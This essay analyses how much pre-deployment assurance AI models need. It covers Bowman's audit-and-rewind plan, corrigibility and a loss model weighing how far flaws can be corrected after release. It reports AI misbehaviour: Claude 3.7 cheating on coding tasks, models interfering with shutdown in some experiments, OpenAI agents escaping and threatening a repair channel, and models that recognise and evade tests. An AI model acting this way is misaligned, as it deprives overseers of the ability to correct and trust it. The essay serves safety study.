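Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to get it right by design. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), he proposes that developers focus on detecting and fixing misalignment. The title refers to the barriers on a bowling lane that send a badly aimed ball back towards the pins.

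The developer trains the model as usual, then audits it at several points during the later training. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour, while other researchers examine the model's internal activity. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause in the training data and logs, rewind the later training as far as necessary, change it and try again. Once the audits stop finding anything, the developer starts to deploy the model and keeps monitoring it. If a warning sign appears at that stage, the developer looks for its cause again. The early rounds roll the model back before any customer depends on it. Anthropic has used a limited version of this method. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed the model cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

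Bowman's plan relies on two guesses. He expects, but is not certain, that the process will reach a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of rounds, and that such a model will be aligned in the ways that matter.

The second guess depends on many different checks. Six checks that each miss 30% of misaligned models would together miss fewer than one in a thousand if their failures were independent (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007). But they would still miss 30% if they all missed the same models, perhaps because those models recognise tests.

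Bowman acknowledges that repeating the process weakens the checks, because a developer that keeps trying until a model passes may end up with one that is good at passing rather than aligned. Suppose the checks together miss 1% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If one training attempt in ten produces an aligned model, the developer gets a pass after about nine attempts on average, with an 8% chance that the model is misaligned. If only one attempt in a thousand produces an aligned model, a pass takes about 91 attempts on average, and the chance that the model is misaligned is 91%. A long run of failures before a pass is therefore a reason to trust the pass less. Bowman thinks that a full set of excellent checks might remain reliable for thousands of rounds, while two or three checks might fail after a handful.

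He intends the plan for AI at about the level of human experts. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might evade the checks in ways that no human tester had imagined. He hopes that by then expert-level AI will be doing much of the safety research. There would still be a critical attempt, because at some point people have to hand that research over to systems they have audited but do not fully understand. Greenblatt, who is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, also thinks most of the problem lies in that handover.

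### A system that might resist repair

No spacecraft has ever tried to prevent its own repair, but an AI system could have a reason to. When Hitomi's software rejected correct readings from its star tracker, it was applying a fixed rule that an engineer could have read in advance. An AI agent told to move a company's records to a new system can't finish if somebody switches it off halfway, and the same is true of almost any other task. It could therefore resist being switched off without malice or a fear of death. An intelligent agent could also look for weaknesses in the repair channel and adapt when engineers closed one.

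Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors proposed four conditions for corrigibility. The system must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down. It must not deceive or manipulate them. It must repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also ensure that any new systems it builds are correctable.

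They found it hard to write down a goal that meets all four. A designer can arrange for the system to score equally well whether or not somebody shuts it down, which removes its reason to resist. But then it also has no reason to keep the off switch working. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, failed to find a formula for corrigibility, but Christiano doesn't think this is much evidence that corrigibility is unattainable. He guesses that breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility, as people breed animals, would probably work across the present range of human behaviour and might break down far beyond it.

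In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether language models accept shutdown. In a typical experiment, a model worked through tasks on a computer it could control and learned partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown in some runs, occasionally even when their instructions told them to allow it. Others always allowed it when told to. The results varied widely with the model and the wording of the instructions.

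Critics think these experiments mostly measure how a model handles conflicting instructions, since it has been told to finish the tasks and treats the shutdown as an obstacle. When researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the interference became much rarer or stopped. Critics also call the scenarios contrived and suspect that the models were playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, acknowledge that such behaviour has appeared in only a small fraction of runs and in artificial settings. They fear that people will get used to each slightly more competent attempt and dismiss it, until one succeeds.

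The critics' explanation seems more likely for the models tested so far, and it is partly reassuring, because a developer can rewrite an unclear instruction. But the off switch is still disabled even if the model misunderstood, just as the bad command to Viking 1 did its damage though no one intended it. In July, OpenAI's agents also threatened the company's repair channel, apparently while looking for test answers. The experiments are weak evidence about a much more capable system, which might accept shutdown in a test but refuse it when refusing would work.

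### Evidence for each side

After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. It changed the design, and six of the seven later missions meant to land on the Moon did so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't learn from failures in this way, because they retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare without finding out what went wrong inside it. This slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI identified the training changes that probably made GPT-4o flatter people and could reverse them. But it could not locate the fault inside the model the way NASA traced the fire to wiring.

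AI developers have far more attempts to learn from. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, a former aerospace engineer describes cubesats, tiny satellites that students and small companies build from standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact or went silent within days, but the failure rate later fell to around 20%. The engineer attributes most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and to beginners who could buy parts that had already flown, so repetition made up for some of what the builders didn't understand.

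An AI developer can repeat tests much more easily than a spacecraft builder can. It can run a million trials, test the exact weights it plans to deploy, and return to a saved copy after a failure, none of which was possible with Mars Observer. However, cubesat builders learned from satellites that failed in orbit, the same environment where the next one would have to work. Low-stakes trials of an AI system differ from the critical attempt because the system can't yet overpower humans, which is the difference that matters most to Yudkowsky.

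An uneventful record therefore does little to settle the disagreement, since both sides expect people to keep control of weak systems. It would be more informative for a developer to write down, before training a new model, how well it expects its current safety methods to work on that model, and then check the forecast. If such forecasts held through several large gains in ability, Christiano and Marks would have the measurement they now lack. If methods that worked on one generation failed without warning on the next, that would support Yudkowsky's view.

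Bowman suggests a harder test, in which researchers who know every check deliberately build a misaligned model to get past them all. If they succeed, the checks are inadequate, but failure is weaker evidence that the checks are adequate, because the researchers will have tried only a few of the many ways a model can be misaligned.

The results of shutdown experiments over time would also help. It would be good news if more capable models accepted shutdown more reliably, including when they had no reason to suspect a test. If more capable models resisted shutdown more, despite clear instructions, that would be among the strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

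Warnings also have to arrive early enough, and somebody has to act on them. OpenAI had weeks of warning before the Hugging Face break-in, which fits Marks's expectation that weaker systems will reveal problems in time to study them. But the tests continued, which fits Christiano's worry about institutions. One participant in the discussion hopes that better tools for examining a model's internal activity will turn critical failures into ordinary ones by catching them in time. Another replies that fear of a competitor would lead a developer to fix the problem and carry on. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against that reply, though holding back one model costs a company much less than stopping work on the next.

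## How much assurance is needed before deployment

Most AI deployments don't put everybody's survival at stake, so a developer can reasonably ask how much testing is enough, given what it could correct later. Pre-deployment assurance is evidence, available before a system is used, that it will not cause unacceptable harm. A developer that keeps its model on servers it controls seems to need less of this evidence than one that publishes the weights.

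### A simple model

The following model is an illustration for this comparison. No agency or developer uses it in this form, and its numbers are hypothetical. Let p be the chance that a system goes into use with a serious flaw that testing missed. Let L be the harm the flaw would do if nobody ever corrected it. The correctable share, r, is the fraction of that harm that correction after deployment would prevent. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such deployments, is

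p × L × (1 − r).

If people will tolerate an expected loss of T per deployment, the limit on p is

p ≤ T / (L × (1 − r)).

With L = 1,000 and T = 1, in whatever unit measures the harm, the limits are:

| Correctable share r | Highest tolerable p |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.001 |

A developer that could prevent 99% of the harm from a flaw after release could accept a one-in-ten chance of releasing it. To keep the expected harm the same, a developer that could prevent none of the harm would have to reduce that chance to one in a thousand.

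The expected loss includes only the harm that correction fails to prevent, so a small error in r matters a great deal when r is high. If r is 0.98 instead of 0.99, the expected loss doubles. Suppose a developer believes r is 0.99 and therefore tests only until p is 0.1. Its expected loss will be 10 if r is actually 0.9, and 100 if r is 0.

When a flaw does steady harm, r is 1 minus the ratio of the correction time to the time the flaw would otherwise have lasted. Suppose a flaw would have lasted the 21 months GPT-4o spent in ChatGPT. If staff corrected it in five days, r would be about 0.99, and if they took a year to notice it, r would be about 0.43. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in had an r of 0, because the agents had finished before OpenAI's alarm went off. One company with one set of servers can therefore have almost any r, depending on the flaw.

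Who chooses T and estimates L also matters. A developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate L and accept too high a p. Expected loss is also the same for a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000, yet many people would accept a higher expected loss to avoid the rare disaster. They can account for this by choosing a smaller T for catastrophic flaws.

### Why an average r misleads

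Suppose 99% of the flaws that survive testing cost 1 each and have an r of 0.99, while the other 1% cost 10,000 each and have an r of 0. A developer that averages cost and r separately across these flaws gets a mean cost of about 101 and a mean r of about 0.98. It then multiplies 101 by 1 − 0.98 and gets an expected loss of about 2 per surviving flaw.

The true figure is about 100, because the large flaws add 100 (0.01 × 10,000 × 1) and the small ones add only 0.01 (0.99 × 1 × 0.01). The calculation with averages is wrong by a factor of 50 because the large flaws are also the ones nobody can correct. Weighting each flaw by its size gives an average r of about 0.01.

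A company's incident log would probably mislead it in the same way. Most entries would be minor faults that staff fixed quickly, so the company would conclude that correction nearly always works. A developer does better to limit the chance of releasing each kind of flaw separately. With T = 1, the small flaws in this example need no limit, but the chance of releasing one of the large ones must stay below one in 10,000.

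Flaws that survive testing are also unlikely to be typical. Staff find the flaws they know how to look for, so the rest tend to be ones they would also be slow to recognise in use. Users' complaints exposed the flattery that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had missed, but a hidden trigger would not prompt complaints. The relevant r is therefore the one for flaws that testing missed, which is probably lower than the r for flaws in general.

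### What trials can establish

If a fault occurs with probability q on each independent use, the staged-rollout formula gives about a 5% chance of seeing no failure in 3/q uses. A developer therefore needs about 3/q failure-free trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below q.

US regulators expect failures that could bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Three billion hours of testing on one aircraft would take more than 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing alone could not establish such reliability for software. AI developers can run billions of trials by using many copies of a model at once, but they mostly can't examine a model's weights the way aircraft engineers can examine the design of their software.

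The rate q measures how often a fault causes failures in a system that has it, whereas p is the chance that the system went into use with a serious flaw. To get p from q, a developer has to estimate how likely the flaw was before testing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that causes a failure once in a million uses, and that testers would recognise the failure at once. After n trials without a failure, p is about 0.1 × e^(−n/1,000,000). An r of 0.99 allows a p of 0.1, so the developer needs no trials for this flaw. An r of 0.9 requires about 2.3 million trials, and an r of 0 requires about 4.6 million.

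On these figures, a developer could make up for losing all means of correction by doubling its trials, assuming that every trial gives the flaw a chance to appear. If one such flaw in 20 is invisible in testing because it needs a future date, a month-long task or an attacker's trick that nobody has invented yet, p cannot fall below 0.005, however many trials the developer runs. The developer could still meet a limit of 0.01 after about 2.9 million trials, but could not meet a limit of 0.001.

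The 3/q rule also holds only if future uses resemble the tests. Even a million more trials of the same kind would not test how the model behaves with new tools, new users or new attacks. A provider that hosts its model can at least keep monitoring it as conditions change.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. They showed that someone who expects to learn more later should be more reluctant to make such a decision than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest. The benefits must exceed the costs by at least the value of the lost chance to learn first, which economists call option value.

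A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it can be worth waiting to learn more first. Suppose publishing the weights of a hosted model now would bring an extra benefit of 10, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw which would then cause a loss of 80. Publishing now would gain 2 on average (10 − 0.1 × 80). The developer could instead host the model for six months and then decide, though the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 8. If six months of hosting were certain to reveal the flaw, the developer would publish only a sound model, and waiting would gain 7.2 on average (0.9 × 8).

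The advantage of waiting depends on what the developer learns from hosting the model. If hosting would reveal the flaw with probability d, waiting is worth 7.2 × d, so it is better than publishing at once only if d is more than about 0.28. If nobody looks for the flaw during the hosted period, waiting only delays the benefits.

Delay can also do harm, some of it irreversible. A patient who might have benefited from AI-assisted research could die before a treatment is found. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new safeguards. It estimated that monitoring alone needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

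Delaying deployment can also put a developer behind its competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the ground it lost to rivals during its September pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a related argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. That could happen, but the argument is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". A rival's carelessness also doesn't justify less testing for flaws that only the developer's own model would introduce.

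Developers can use the model to judge when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose another month of testing would lower p by 0.01. With L = 1,000, the month would reduce the expected loss by 0.1 if r is 0.99 and by 10 if r is 0. A developer should therefore value the same testing 100 times as much when nobody can correct the flaw afterwards.

### How NASA chooses a level of assurance

NASA assigns each uncrewed mission to one of four risk classes, which determine how much assurance it needs, under a procedure called NPR 8705.4. Class A missions must meet the highest standards and take all practical measures to reduce risk. In Class D, NASA accepts a considerable chance of failure and minimal standards in exchange for a cheaper or quicker mission. The 2004 version gave the Hubble telescope and the Saturn probe Cassini as examples of Class A, the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity as Class B, and small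 technology demonstrations as Class D.

The considerations in that version included national importance, cost, complexity and planned lifetime. Two others concerned recoverability, namely whether anyone could maintain the craft in flight and whether NASA could fly the mission again. A mission's class affects whether its engineers can rely on a part whose failure would end the mission. In Class A they need a formal waiver to do so, whereas in Class D they often don't.

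The classes mostly measure what NASA would lose, since a failed probe rarely hurts anyone. An equivalent scheme for AI models would have to include harm to people outside the project, and the developer's investment would be a poor guide to that harm.

### Thresholds and safety cases

AI developers decide how much assurance a model needs mainly by what it can do. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. If a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help novices make a biological weapon, the developer has to add safeguards.

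OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three kinds of ability, including biological and chemical ones. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development as well. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists criteria for tracking a risk this way, including that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI therefore concentrates its strictest safeguards on harms with an r near 0, which is a sensible way to avoid being misled by an average.

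The framework is less clear about how small p has to be. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's safeguards sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". This gap became more important on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for hacking. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

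One way to fill the gap is with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such cases. Researchers at Anthropic who sketched parts of one for advanced AI think safety probably can't be guaranteed mathematically. Ideally, they would want the argument to establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. That probability corresponds roughly to p × (1 − r), the chance that a flaw gets through and correction then fails.

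On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

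The guidelines do include some demanding procedures. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior staff then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security hole, invalidates the case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines apply only to training by reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

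OpenAI described its approach to deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI relies most on isolating and monitoring the model at the research stage, when it knows least about the model's behaviour, and relies more on the model's alignment as access widens. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, and covers models used outside the company and, for some risks, inside it.

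In the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For a model that could help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer has to show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing its weights. Developers can support the argument with restrictions on the model or with quick detection of misuse, so correction after release counts to some extent.

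Anthropic gives no figure for how strong the argument must be, and says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be enough. It treats these standards as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't commit to following them if other companies don't. It promises to publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its justification relies on competitors' models being just as risky, its board and an oversight trust must approve the report.

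### Do developers ask for more before publishing weights?

*Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given way", and mentions publishing weights and offering a hosted service as different ways. This suggests that assurance should be specific to the release method, because an argument that depends on the provider's filters does not cover copies that run without them.

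OpenAI goes some way towards a separate standard for open-weight models. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes the release of weights among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date, and OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before publishing it. But it compared the result with the same High threshold that it uses for hosted models, and did not ask for a lower p.

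The main text of Anthropic's policy has no separate rule for open weights, but its argument about theft implies one. If a developer has to show that stealing the weights wouldn't make it much easier for a thief to cause a catastrophe, it would be hard to justify publishing them unless the model is safe without the provider's filters. Developers who publish weights as a business have more need of an explicit rule.

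None of these companies' frameworks combines a capability threshold with an explicit estimate of how much the developer could correct. The closest may be OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, which would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building a more powerful system. OpenAI proposed comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Anews reports that the first threshold would depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. Developers detect faults by monitoring, so the proposal would in effect limit a model's power according to one part of the developer's ability to correct it.

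### What each kind of release calls for

The differences between releases come mainly from what a developer can still do afterwards.

| Deployment | What correction can do | What the developer should show first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Stop the model quickly, if staff notice | Isolation and monitoring that hold against the model's own abilities |
| Hosted model answering questions | Change the model for every user at once | Low risk of severe misuse, working monitoring, a rehearsed rollback |
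| Hosted agent using other software | Stop further actions, but undo few of them | All of the above, plus narrow permissions, automatic stops and tested backups |
| Open-weight model | Reach only users who want the correction | Low risk even after skilled people have retrained it |

The case for relying on correction after deployment is strongest for a hosted model that only answers questions, provided that its flaws are visible and do their harm gradually. If a dangerous answer could help someone start an epidemic, almost none of the harm could be reversed, even though the provider controls the servers. The developer then needs nearly as much assurance as for an open-weight model.

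The correctable share, r, of an open-weight model can be above 0 because some users will switch to a corrected version. For deliberate misuse, though, the developer should assume that r is 0.

It should also leave a margin for better attacks in later years, so a test result just below a danger threshold is too close.

More testing may be unable to provide that assurance. In the earlier example, p could not fall below 0.005 because one flaw in 20 never appeared in tests. With r = 0 and T = 1, the formula then allows L to be at most 200, not 1,000. The developer would have to reduce the harm a flaw could do, by publishing a weaker model or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. That seems more reliable than trying to prove a powerful model flawless.

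A safety case can also become invalid after release. If researchers discover a new attack on a hosted model, the provider can suspend the model while it revises the safety case. The developer of an open-weight model has to make a safety case that will still hold years later, or accept that it may fail when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### Earning credit for correction

A developer that wants to test less because it can correct problems after deployment should have to show that it can correct them. Control of the servers is not enough evidence, since Knight Capital controlled its own router too. The hypothetical four-step correction described earlier, with a 90% chance of success at each step, would work about 66% of the time. If a successful correction prevented all the harm and a failed one prevented none, r would be 0.66. The limit on p would then be about 0.003, which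 is much closer to the limit for a model nobody can correct than to the limit of 0.1 when r is 0.99.

OpenAI has started to publish times for some of the steps. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which checks whether each research job still has permission to use a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) attributes the delay to a store of recent permissions that helps the system handle many requests. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests, much as a spacecraft enters safe mode after a fault. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

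CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect a problem or decide what to do. Nearly all of OpenAI's delay in July came from detection, so a faster switch would have made little difference. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent measurements and no count of how often it has used the system or how many alarms were false. The system applies to research, and OpenAI uses other controls for the models that customers use.

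Detection times would be more informative about r. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed records of the July incident through its new monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. A September incident is better evidence than the replay because nobody arranged it. A model in training reached the internet through a faulty setting, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both accounts come from OpenAI.

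A developer can collect such evidence by rehearsing. Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down some of its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers can see whether the service keeps running. Similarly, a small team at an AI provider could plant a harmless fault in a model without telling the staff who monitor it, and measure how long they take to notice. The staff would then restore an earlier version, along with its filters and instructions, on the provider's own servers and those of its cloud partners.

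Some rehearsals should remove a tool that staff expect to have. If all the remedies depend on one set of administrator accounts, locking those accounts for an hour would reveal a single point of failure like the one that ended Viking 1's mission. Other rehearsals should include customers, because a provider may hesitate to withdraw a model if hospitals have no replacement ready. Each rehearsal also has to match the real system, which NASA's simulator for SOHO failed to do.

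By the 3/q rule, a developer needs about 30 successful rehearsals in a row to show with 95% confidence that correction fails less than 10% of the time, and about 300 to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. At one rehearsal a week, 30 would take seven months and 300 would take nearly six years, longer than most models stay in use. Developers can automate some rehearsals and run them daily, but not those that test people's judgement. Until developers have better evidence, an r of 0.9 is a more defensible assumption than 0.99, even for the flaws they are best at correcting.

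Promises to respond quickly are weaker evidence than measured response times. After the June suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic said it would start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, but it did not say how soon the measures would take effect. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels at all hours.

### Two objections

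Nobody can precisely estimate r for a flaw that nobody has found, because a developer doesn't know how long it will take to notice the flaw, what it will do, or whether it will interfere with the repair. The same problem applies to p and L, which is partly why the frameworks use words such as "strong argument" instead of numbers.

The formula is still useful for finding which uncertainty matters. A developer can calculate the limit on p for a range of values of r and see whether its decision changes. If a release is acceptable even when r is 0, the dispute about r doesn't affect the decision. If it is acceptable only when r is above 0.95, the developer is relying on a claim that it probably can't prove. When there is no evidence about r for a severe kind of flaw, using 0 is the cautious choice. The one-attempt dispute concerns systems that could disable their own off switch. For such a system,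 r would be 0 and L so large that no test could show that p was below the limit.

The other objection is that people test less carefully when they expect to be able to fix problems later. Some of the evidence supports this. For example, SOHO's operators repeated a shortcut after getting away with it once, and CrowdStrike chose not to release its rule files in stages. In both cases, recovery or replacement was usually easy, which may have made the risk look smaller than it was.

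A developer can limit this effect by having one team set minimum tests that apply whatever r is, and another judge how much credit to give the rehearsals. Staff could then use the credit to widen access sooner, but not to skip a test for a severe harm. OpenAI's requirement for a dissenting report from another team could serve this purpose if that team also had to challenge claims about correction.

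NASA designed Hubble so that astronauts could service it, and also held it to the strict assurance standards of Class A. Hubble still reached orbit in 1990 with a main mirror of slightly the wrong shape, although some ground tests had shown signs of the error. Because the telescope was designed for servicing, astronauts were able to fit corrective optics in 1993, but by then it had been taking blurred pictures for more than three years.
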